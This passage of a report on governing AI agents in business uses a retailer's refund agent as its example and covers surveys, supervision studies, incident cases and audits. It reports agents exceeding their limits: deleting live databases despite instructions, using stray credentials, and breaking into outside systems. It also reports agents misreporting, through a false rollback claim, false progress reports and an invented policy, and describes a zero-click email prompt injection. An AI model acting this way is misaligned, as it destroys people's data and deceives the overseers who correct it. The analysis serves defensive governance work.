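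The interviews give more detail on how teams keep agents reliable. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, and has some freedom only within each stage. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, and three ran them in an isolated copy of the system. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

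Of the 29 survey respondents who answered, 69% had agents that retrieve confidential data. Yet the interviewed teams put output quality ahead of security, and for security they mostly relied on restrictions like read-only access. Asked for the biggest challenge, 38% of respondents chose technical performance and 3% (one person) chose transparency and governance. These are developers' priorities, and a retailer's data protection officer would presumably rank them differently.

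Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of test cases, and only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff it replaced. A retailer that skips this comparison can't tell whether its agent wrongly refuses more customers than its employees did. The retailer needs to measure the employees' error rate before the agent takes over, because they may no longer be doing the work afterwards.

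### How much has changed since 2025

The interviewed teams mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have long since overtaken. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, covers the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. Its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside software development. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

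Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objects that all of these figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI employees or paid contractors wrote the study, and OpenAI profits if other companies think they are falling behind. Still, a company can count its own users fairly reliably, while the estimates of how long a task would take a person are less reliable.

A typical limit of ten steps is probably out of date for coding agents, but it may have lasted longer for agents that handle refunds. The interviewed teams set their limits partly because agents planned unpredictably. Better models reduce that problem, but they don't make a mistaken £400 refund easier to recover.

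### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to show how people supervise an agent over time. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can let it run without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions behind them in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

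Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The study shows that experienced users stay involved, but it doesn't show that they supervise well, because it doesn't measure what share of the agent's mistakes they caught.

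When an agent asks for permission every time, people may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for permission requests. That figure doesn't establish fatigue by itself, because a careful person would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. Distinguishing fatigue from careful review would require planting errors among the requests, as on the refund desk.

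Auto mode replaces many permission requests with an automated check. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that it is better than constant requests, but points out that by Anthropic's figures it would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept staff from reading the data. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Claude sometimes labelled calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true rate is probably lower. But customers may also review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't observe. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where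 step-by-step approval takes the most work.

Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible. This figure is reassuring about agents in general but is weak evidence about refunds, because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where an engineer can usually undo a change, and customer service made up a few percent at most. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The refund for the coat takes about five tool calls, and two of them, the payment and the email, are irreversible or close to it.

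Based on these findings, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require human approval of every action, because this would add friction without necessarily adding safety. It says regulators should look instead at whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and gains from lighter rules, but the experiments on automation bias give some independent support to its doubts about approval. This standard is harder to apply to a refund desk than to a programmer who watches one agent work on her own project and can test the result before using it. Nobody watches each refund conversation, and the money may be gone before anyone could interrupt. The retailer therefore still needs to require advance approval for refunds above the limit.

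### What developers disclose about safety

Few vendors publish enough about their safety practices for a retailer choosing an agent to compare them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records what is known about the legal terms, capabilities, autonomy, interactions with other systems, evaluation and safety of 30 widely used agents. According to *Further Details*, a page by Staufer, Feng and colleagues on the Index's website, the Index describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, and 13 of the 30, including Microsoft Copilot Studio, are for business workflows.

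According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers share plenty about what their agents can do but withhold evidence about safety, and disclosure is "dangerously lagging". The researchers used public information and wrote to the developers. They looked for safety items including guardrails, outside testing and known incidents, and found nothing on 63% of the items for business agents, 64% for agents that operate a web browser and 43% for chat agents.

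A developer with an empty entry may still have tested its agent. Vendors of business software often show security documents to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so the retailer may learn more by asking than the Index could. The customer with the coat doesn't have that option, nor does a small shop that buys its agent online with a credit card.

### What worries governance staff

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who oversee AI in large companies or advise on it. Some of these companies let employees build agents without writing code and had ended up with thousands that nobody monitored, which the interviewees called "agent sprawl". Nearly all of them wanted to begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are still active.

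The interviewees' most specific worry was that an agent usually inherits the permissions of the employee who created it. One interviewee in healthcare explained that an employee with access to patients' records could build an agent and share it with a colleague who lacks that access. The colleague could then get the records by asking the agent. On the refund desk, a manager who can see fraud notes might build an agent to summarise accounts and share it with temporary staff, without noticing that it shows them the fraud notes. Other interviewees worried about chains of agents in different companies, or asked where in such a chain they could find the "kill switch".

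The paper also reports a survey of 370 executives. Software that blocks policy violations was rated critical or highly critical to trusting an agent's decisions by 80.2% of them, and audit trails by 76.1%. The paper's figure of 40% for human oversight of important decisions counts only those who chose "highly critical", so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

Both authors work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and they end by proposing an "agent card" that such software could generate. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common a problem is, but they do help explain how it arises. The healthcare example describes a real weakness in access control, regardless of who reports it.

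### How many firms have had an agent go wrong

Cawley's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (2026) and The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) both report on a survey that the Harris Poll ran for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. According to The News International, Harris surveyed 685 chief information officers in eight countries. In the UK, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

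This covers much milder events than "gone rogue" suggests. If the refund agent refused a refund for the coat because it was still using the 30-day returns policy, it broke company policy and affected a customer, so a CIO could truthfully answer yes.

The UK figure probably also comes from a small sample. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in an earlier round of the survey, only 75 of 600 CIOs were in the UK, all at large organisations. If the number was similar this time, the true share among such CIOs could be from about 42% to 64%. Even the low end is above 31%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, although one country will often stand out in a comparison of eight. British agents might behave worse, or British CIOs might notice more or define policy more strictly.

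Other surveys give very different numbers. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) covers research by ServiceNow, and *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (DIGIT, 2026) covers research by Gravitee. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey that the research firm EMA carried out for Cequence Security.

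| Company behind the survey | What it sells | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Workflow software and agents | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% of UK firms |
| Cequence | Security software | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65% of 202 technology and security leaders |
| Cequence | Security software | The same, with a measurable impact on the organisation | 29% of the same leaders |
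| Dataiku | Software for building and managing AI | An agent breaking policy and affecting the business or customers | 53% of UK CIOs, 31% overall |
| Gravitee | Software for managing agents and connections between systems | An AI agent security incident | Half of firms |

The two Cequence rows are the clearest evidence that the wording of a question affects the result, because the same people answered both questions. Asking about measurable impact reduced the figure by more than half.

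The share of firms that report an incident also depends on how many agents each firm runs, because small chances add up across agents as they do across repeated test runs. If each agent independently has a 1% chance per year of causing an incident that somebody notices, the chance of at least one is about 10% for a firm with 10 agents, 50% for one with 70 and 87% for one with 200. Two surveys could therefore find 50% and 87% even if the agents were equally safe, because one surveyed firms with more agents. The share of firms with an incident will probably keep rising as they add agents, even if each agent becomes somewhat safer.

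None of these figures is an error rate. Estimating one would require counts of how many actions the agents took and how many went wrong, which many firms couldn't provide. Firms also report only what they notice. In the Cequence survey, only seven of the 202 organisations usually learned of out-of-scope actions first from a customer or partner. That may mean internal monitoring works, or that customers seldom complain when an agent wrongly refuses them a refund.

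### Telling agents from people

The widely repeated claim that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell what an AI agent did from what a person did comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good security practice. It originally appeared in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), an online survey from January 2026 with 228 responses from IT and security staff.

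When asked how clearly organisations could distinguish AI agents' actions from humans', 32% of respondents answered "very clearly". The other 68% included people who chose a milder positive answer. The body of the report keeps the word "very", but the executive summary and the press release, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), drop it. The headline of IT Pro's article, *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, also changes organisations to workers.

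In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to their context or to whoever started them. Most of those agreed only "somewhat", so the result is weak evidence of good records. Still, a headline based on this figure instead of the 68% would have given the opposite impression of the same organisations.

Another result in Baron's report is more solid because it asks about a fact. When an agent acts, 43% of organisations at least sometimes have it use a shared service account, and 31% have it use a person's own identity. Either arrangement hides the agent's part in the log. Only 36% gave agents dedicated identities. (Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

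Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions. It sells software that manages agents' identities and access.

### Sellers and their surveys

Companies tend to sponsor surveys that find a need for what they sell. Aembit's survey found gaps in identity management. Dataiku's found that 87% of UK CIOs see the uncontrolled spread of agents as a challenge. In a survey of 850 executives by Denodo, which sells software for managing access to data, 67% of organisations reported struggling with data security and access controls for AI (Martin, 2026, *Most organisations face data trust barrier to AI, Denodo study finds*). *The trust problem with agentic AI is really a data problem* (Hale, 2026) discusses a report by Boomi, which sells software for connecting data.

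These sponsors can shape a survey's message without inventing anything, because they choose the topic, where to draw the line between good and bad answers, and which result goes in the headline. For example, 64% of Baron's respondents were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, but the press release's headline didn't mention this.

People who repeat a survey's figures may also leave out its sponsor's commercial interest. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, cites a finding that 64% of business leaders and engineers said their organisations deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. It describes the source, Monte Carlo, as an AI research firm, but Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI.

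Deloitte's 2026 *State of AI in the Enterprise* reports that only about one organisation in five has mature governance for agents. Deloitte's idea of maturity is sensible and includes clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails. But organisations assessed themselves, and two with identical controls could easily rate themselves differently. Like other consultancies, Deloitte also has an interest in a low figure because it advises companies on governance.

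### Findings that several sources support

Some findings recur across surveys with different sponsors and questions, including gaps in records of what agents did. In the Dataiku survey, 49% of UK CIOs could supply an audit trail of an agent's actions. In the Cequence survey, just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete one for a particular agent's past 30 days. About half of the organisations in each survey therefore had trouble with these records. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) reports a more pessimistic result from a survey for Strata Identity, another identity company, in which 84% of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access. That question measures confidence, though, and a cautious security manager may doubt a good system.

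Many organisations also lack a complete register of their agents. The governance staff in the interviews wanted one above all, and 47% of the Cequence respondents lacked a reliable one. According to a release carried by AAP in June 2026, two-thirds of organisations lacked full visibility of their agents.

The best-supported finding is that most organisations keep a person involved in the riskier work. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review the rest, 24% used human review for most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously. Developers gave Pan and colleagues a similar account, and Anthropic found signs of the same pattern in its usage records. These sources have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. They agree that a person is present, but they don't measure how many bad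 actions that person stops.

The surveys are not fully independent of each other, because the CSA ran three of them and IT and security staff answered most of the questions. These staff may report gaps to get a bigger budget, or hide gaps because they are responsible for them.

### Having a policy and enforcing it

Reports also repeatedly describe a gap between written rules and working controls. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the Cequence report, told Mascellino that "the gap is between what's written down and what's enforced". TechIntelPro, covering the CSA survey that produced the figures on human review, also compares what organisations believed about their agents with what they found.

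| Policy or belief | Practice | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 87% require every agent to have its own identity | 54.5% consistently enforce this | Mascellino |
| 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no more access than they need | 32.7% give agents least privilege | Mascellino |
| 59% restrict sensitive actions by policy | 32% check them while the agent runs | Baron |
| 68% are highly confident that they know about their agents | 82% discovered unknown agents in the past year | TechIntelPro |
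| 95% have targets for how quickly to recover from an incident | Nearly half of these targets are informal or loosely defined | AAP |

The first row is the strongest evidence because a single question separated organisations that enforce the rule from those that only have it. More than a third of those with the rule didn't enforce it consistently. The third row is less clear, since software may enforce some of the policies respondents had in mind. The fourth row isn't necessarily a contradiction, because an organisation that searched properly and found a forgotten agent has some reason to feel more confident afterwards.

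Enforcement is weakest when the agent acts. Only 34.2% of the Cequence respondents checked at that point whether an agent had authority for the action. The others relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. About a third could detect and contain an out-of-scope action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent applying the wrong returns policy at two refunds a minute would issue 360 refunds in three hours.

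Retired agents are easy to forget. About 30% of the pilots in the Cequence survey had stopped for good or paused indefinitely, and many of the agents from those pilots still had their passwords and access to live systems. If the retailer tries out two refund agents and chooses one, the other may still be able to issue refunds a year later.

A retailer can check in an afternoon, without a survey, how well it can trace and stop refunds made by its agents. It could pick one refund from last month and time how long it takes to find out which agent made it, which version of the policy applied and who approved it. It could also withdraw the agent's access at a quiet time and see whether the refunds stop.

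## What reported incidents show

Reports of individual incidents describe what went wrong with an agent, whereas surveys usually only count the firms affected. The best-documented incidents have quite different causes.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an application with a Replit coding agent that could run commands on the live database. He had declared a code freeze, and according to SFist (2025) the agent's instructions were to show all proposed changes before making them. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Lemkin found out while working with the agent and posted screenshots on X.

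The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive offered a refund and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. Without that separation, the code freeze had depended entirely on the agent following its instructions.

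In the screenshots, the agent describes the deletion as a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and writes that it "panicked". This confession, which press coverage emphasised, is weak evidence about the cause because the agent had just given a false account of whether the data was recoverable.

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. Abdelwahab, writing for PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent found a long-lived access token on the disk and used it to order the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page describes the token as broadly scoped. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored alongside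 the database.

The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively halted some rental businesses, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Railway eventually recovered the data. Its dashboard had always delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletions ordered by software took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both.

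A token that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour delay would have made it easy to undo. The case also shows that Replit's remedy of separating test and live systems does little if the test system contains a credential for the live one.

A retailer can use a delay too. If it held each refund for an hour before paying, staff who noticed a fault could cancel all the refunds from the past hour, which would be 120 at two a minute. The customer with the coat would get her £60 an hour later, which she probably wouldn't notice.

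### A leak that researchers found first

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that gathers information and writes reports, and users can let it read their Gmail. In 2025 the security company Radware found that an email containing hidden instructions could make the agent send private data from the inbox to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw after Radware disclosed it.

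Radware found this flaw by looking for it, and the published accounts identify no victim. They show that a widely used agent was vulnerable to the attack, but not that anyone lost data. Radware later found a related flaw, which OpenAI patched in December 2025. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that data theft had already occurred by then, but a language model wrote that summary and could easily have misreported a researcher's demonstration as a theft.

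The absence of known victims isn't very reassuring either, because people are less likely to notice that their agent has forwarded an email than that a database is missing. On a refund desk, the rule that lets the agent email only the customer whose record it has read would stop such a leak.

### Stolen credentials

In August 2025 attackers used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for website visitors sold by Salesloft, to copy data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Many of Salesloft's customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Google's security researchers found that the attackers spent about ten days copying the data and searching it for passwords and keys. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

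One victim was Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft. It found that the attackers had taken the text of its customers' support cases. That text included 104 of Cloudflare's own access tokens, and Cloudflare replaced all of the tokens. Salesloft and Salesforce had by then revoked Drift's access.

The chat agent made no mistake and the attackers did not have to manipulate it, so a better model or an approval step would not have helped. Short-lived tokens, limited to the records Drift needed and to requests from Salesloft's own network, would have given the attackers much less access. A retailer that buys a refund agent faces the same risk if the vendor holds a permanent key to the retailer's customer records.

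### An invented policy

In April 2025, the AI agent that answered Cursor's support emails invented a company policy. Some customers were being logged out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote in and received a reply from "Sam" saying that a subscription covered only one device. The customer posted the reply on Reddit, and others said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised, attributed the logouts to a security change, refunded the customer and promised to label the agent's replies as AI.

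The agent needed only permission to send a reply to do this damage, not access to payments or databases. Unlike in the Air Canada case, where the correct policy was on the airline's website, there was no document for the agent to misread, so a check for outdated policies would not have caught the error. The missing control was a rule that the agent may state a policy only when the software has retrieved a supporting passage from a current document, and must otherwise pass the case to a person.

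A customer exposed the mistake. Someone who believed "Sam" would have bought a second subscription or left, and Cursor might never have known why.

### ChatGPT users' images

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. These were research agents inside the company, not a product that customers were using (Oduah, 2026, *OpenAI admits AI agents posted ChatGPT users' images online in error*). But the images came from real people, so the case resembles a customer-service deployment more than most laboratory accidents do.

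The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models partly on users' data. According to a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, company teams were reviewing logs of the agents' past activity and still finding previously unknown cases. OpenAI had begun that review after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether the images identified real people.

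The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI got the hosting companies to remove most of the images. It had already tightened the controls on its research systems in August. Those systems needed to be blocked from sending users' data to any outside site that OpenAI had not approved.

OpenAI removes account details before training and filters out names and contact information. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as a result, the company can't link the leaked images to accounts. This protects users' privacy, but it also leaves OpenAI with no direct way to tell them what happened.

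Reports also differ on what the users had agreed to. Oduah says they had authorised the use of their data. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, explains that they had not opted out, which is much weaker consent. OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts unless an administrator opts in. A retailer whose staff used business accounts was therefore probably unaffected, but a customer's photograph that an employee pasted into a personal account may have been exposed.

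### Cyera's 188 cases

Five or six incidents can't show which kinds of failure are common. The largest attempt to collect more is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data security company Cyera. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including incident databases, security news, AI safety research and developers' online discussions. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, select the relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They regard the remaining 344 cases as verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of them, an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

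They sort the cases by effect, roughly from least to most immediate damage. The table gives their count for each group and splits the largest group into its four parts.

| What happened | Cases | An example from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak access control, or an agent exceeding its permissions | 59 | An agent moved nearly all of a user's available digital currency from one of the user's accounts to another |
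| Exposed data or secrets | 22 | A coding agent displayed secret keys despite an instruction not to |
| Deleted data or code | 65 | PocketOS |
| Disrupted services | 30 | An Amazon agent deleted and recreated part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours |
| Silent errors in records | 23 | An agent wrote false progress reports that hid failed steps |
| Financial loss | 19 | A loop made 2.3 million paid requests over one weekend |

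These figures add up to 218, which is neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to two groups, or the groups may include cases with an attacker, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also describe the 188 as cases without an attacker in one place and as cases involving live company systems in another.

Some of the examples are doubtful too. Three incidents reported as separate each ended in a $47,000 bill, so they may be retellings of one story. The leak of 3.7 million customer records from Sears's chatbot service seems to have come from a badly configured database, which would be a security failure with or without an agent. Several other cases rest on one user's complaint to a software maker. The collection also includes stalled robotaxis, which have little to do with office agents.

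Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of Agent Guardian, a product Cyera sells, so the company gains if agents look dangerous even without attackers. The post's collection of incidents is still a useful catalogue of how agents fail because readers can look up many of the cases, though the totals are less trustworthy.

### Public incident databases

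Two public databases cover agents along with other kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database gathers several reports under one entry. Its *SaaStr* entry, on the Replit deletion, qualifies the central claims with "reportedly". The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes AI-generated summaries, with a reason for classing each event as an incident, which involves actual harm, or a hazard, which is a flaw that could have led to harm. The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025), on Radware's first discovery, bases its classification only on the fact that the flaw could have exposed data.

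Both databases depend on what the press has published, and early reports are often wrong about how bad the damage was.

| Incident | Incident record | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | "Permanent data loss" (OECD) | Lemkin recovered the data (Fortune) |
| PocketOS | "Significant data loss" (OECD); some recent data permanently lost (Halamish and Tokarev) | Railway recovered all of the customer's data (Abdelwahab) |

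The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) both keep the alarming first account. Railway has an interest in reporting a recovery, but Tom's Hardware reported it too. Anyone using these incident databases should look for a later account from the people who restored the systems. Cyera's collection can't settle such disagreements because it drew on both databases.

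### What a case can prove

One good case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. After the Replit incident, a company can't reasonably argue that a clear instruction will keep an agent away from its live data. A case can also reveal a sequence of events that nobody would have thought to test. At PocketOS, a failed login led to a forgotten token, and then to a deletion command that took effect immediately. A retailer can check its own systems for each step in that sequence.

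Cases are much weaker evidence about frequency. If agents take $N$ actions, a share $h$ of them cause harm, and a share $q$ of the harmful ones become public, the number of public cases is

$$R = N \times h \times q$$

Only $R$, the number of publicly reported incidents, is known. A hundred public cases could come from a billion actions, if one in a million caused harm and a tenth of those harms became public. They could also come from ten million actions, if one in a thousand caused harm and a hundredth of those harms became public. Both scenarios produce the same number of reported incidents, but each action in the second is a thousand times more likely to cause harm.

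Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If they are right, $N$ grew, and the harm per action could have stayed the same or even fallen. Reporters and developers also pay more attention to a type of accident once it is famous, which raises $q$.

Some kinds of failure become public more often than others. A deleted database stops the business, and software developers tend to post about such incidents. Halamish and Tokarev think that leaks and weak access controls are heavily underreported, because companies may fix them quietly or never notice. *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a similar concern among experts that agents may be exceeding their scope inside businesses without anyone knowing. The table is therefore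 not good evidence that deletion is three times as common as exposed data. A retailer's most likely failure, a polite email wrongly refusing £60, hardly appears in any of these sources.

Hindsight can make a missing control look more effective than it is. Limiting the token would have saved PocketOS's database, but the case can't show how often limited tokens fail elsewhere or how many deletions they have prevented. Companies don't publish reports when an agent tries to delete something and is blocked.

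### When the refund agent goes wrong

Suppose a customer calls a retailer because its refund agent has emailed her someone else's address and order history. The retailer should stop the agent before investigating whether it confused two accounts or an outsider manipulated it.

The employee who takes the call should be able to stop the agent without a manager's permission. The off switch should be in the software that runs the agent's tools, where it can block emails and refunds from every copy of the agent at once, including any already queued. Telling the agent to stop or repair the damage is not enough. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed for TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen it with further actions based on the first. While the agent is stopped, staff should take over the waiting customers.

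Organisations are often much slower than this. In a survey of 600 security chiefs for Trellix, a security company, detection and response took 15 hours on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*).

The retailer next revokes the agent's credentials, because a stolen token keeps working after the agent has stopped. It must also revoke tokens held by the vendor, as the Drift case shows, and should search for forgotten ones, as the PocketOS case shows. The retailer should disable the agent's account rather than delete it, since deleting it could destroy evidence.

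The retailer should preserve the records before it repairs anything. It needs copies of the conversations, tool calls, approvals and agent memory, along with the versions of the model, instructions and returns policy in use that morning. It should also ask the vendor and the payment company to suspend any automatic deletion of their logs.

Some actions are harder to reverse than others. The retailer can pay a refund that the agent wrongly refused, but once an email is sent, it can only ask the recipient to delete it. Restoring last night's backup to undo changes to customer records would also erase this morning's genuine orders, so correcting the affected records one by one is often safer. Staff should test what they can recover instead of relying on what the agent tells them. Vanlightly, who writes about software systems, considers Lemkin lucky to have tried the rollback after the agent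 told him it was impossible.

To find everyone affected, the retailer has to look for every case of the fault, not just answer the people who complain. If the agent confused customers with the same name, staff should check every email it sent to customers who share a name. If it used the old returns policy, they should reopen every refusal between day 31 and day 45.

People affected by an incident need to know what happened, which of their details were involved and whom to call. Legal deadlines for telling regulators may already be running. The message also has to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI discovered in August that its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, and told the government on 10 September by writing to a general inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called this unacceptable. A retailer whose agent has disrupted a courier's booking system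 should phone the courier's security team, and will need the number beforehand.

Before restarting the agent, the retailer should be able to reproduce the failure on a copy of the system and show that the fix prevents it. It should also look for the same cause elsewhere. Mills reports that OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security breach, and only later concluded that it was part of a wider pattern in how its models pursued difficult tasks. If the refund agent mixes up two customers in an email, the refund tool may be able to pay the wrong customer too.

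The head of customer service, who owns the agent, then decides whether to restart it. For the first week after a restart, an employee could approve every email containing personal details. The retailer could also add the morning's failed case to the tests it reruns before each change. If nobody can establish the cause, the agent can go back to looking up orders while people send the emails.

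## Audits, certification and insurance

A head of customer service who decides whether to restart the refund agent is judging a system she is responsible for, so customers, regulators and insurers have good reason to want an independent opinion. There are four main ways to check an agent, and a company that has passed one may never have tried the others.

| Check | Who usually does it | Evidence they need | What a clean result means |
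|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the management system | Internal auditors or an outside certification body | Policies, risk assessments, training records, interviews | The retailer has routines for managing AI and follows them |
| Technical test of the agent | The retailer's own testers or a security company | Access to the agent with the tools and limits it has in use | This version passed these test cases |
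| Review of actions in use | Internal auditors or an outside firm | Payment records, conversations, approvals, old versions of the policy | The reviewers found no failures among the actions they examined |
| Investigation after an incident | Security specialists, sometimes appointed by an insurer | Logs, credentials and software versions preserved from the time | The investigators found the cause and no sign of it elsewhere |

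A retailer could pass an audit of its management system while its agent wrongly refused every coat returned on day 38. A technical test might also miss the fault if the testers worked from the same outdated policy as the agent. A review of the agent's actions would probably find it, but only after some customers had lost money.

Besides giving the agent tasks, technical testers can deliberately introduce faults to see whether the rest of the system contains them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called chaos testing. On the refund desk, testers could make the warehouse agent falsely confirm that a coat has come back, and see whether anything stops the refund. The paper is a plan for insuring agents, written by people from insurers, AI companies and universities. Three of them, including the lead author, work for the Artificial Intelligence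 Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies agents and sells insurance for them.

The quality of an investigation depends on the records. The law firm Bristows, in *Spotlight on agentic AI*, advises deployers to specify in their contracts where each supplier keeps its logs and how to combine them. It also suggests having the agent record its reason for each payment or change at the time. Investigators can then compare the stated reason with the tool calls.

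### An audit of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer hires an outside auditor after the agent's first year, in which it took 100,000 actions. (The findings below are invented.)

The auditor starts with the inventory of agents. She asks the payment company for a list of every credential that can issue refunds and compares it with the retailer's own register. The list includes one credential missing from the register, which belongs to an agent from a pilot that ended in the spring.

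The register names the head of customer service as the refund agent's owner. The auditor asks her to stop the agent at a quiet time. If she has to call the vendor and wait for a reply, she doesn't have the control the register implies.

Next, the auditor compares the permissions the agent has with those it has used in the past 90 days. The agent can edit delivery addresses but has never done so, so the retailer can probably remove that permission. She also applies the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues give as an example of good practice. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three risky abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The refund agent has all three, because it reads customers' emails, looks up their records, and sends messages and refunds. The retailer replies that the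 agent can email only the current customer and refund only the original card, so an outsider who manipulated it would gain little. That answer is reasonable, but the auditor should test both limits herself.

She then draws 300 refunds at random from the payment company's records, because a sample from the agent's log could never include a refund that the log had missed. For each refund, she looks for the authority behind it: an order belonging to that customer, a returns policy in force that day that allowed the refund, and a named approver if it was over £100. She draws a separate sample of refusals from the conversations, because refusals don't appear in the payment records.

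The auditor checks approvals by comparing what the employee accepted with what the payment system did. In one case, an employee approved £240 to the customer's original card, but the money went to a card added an hour later, which a log that recorded only "approved" would not have shown.

The auditor also lists every change since the last technical test. The vendor switched to a new model three weeks ago and nobody reran the tests, so the test report describes an agent the retailer no longer uses.

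Finally, she reads the complaints. Complaints don't come from a random sample of customers, so she can't use them to estimate an error rate, but they can point to faults her sample missed. She sorts them by the age of the order and finds a cluster between days 31 and 45. She then pulls every refusal in that range.

### What 300 clean actions show

Suppose all 300 refunds in the sample turn out to be correct. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen actions contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor wants the highest failure rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time:

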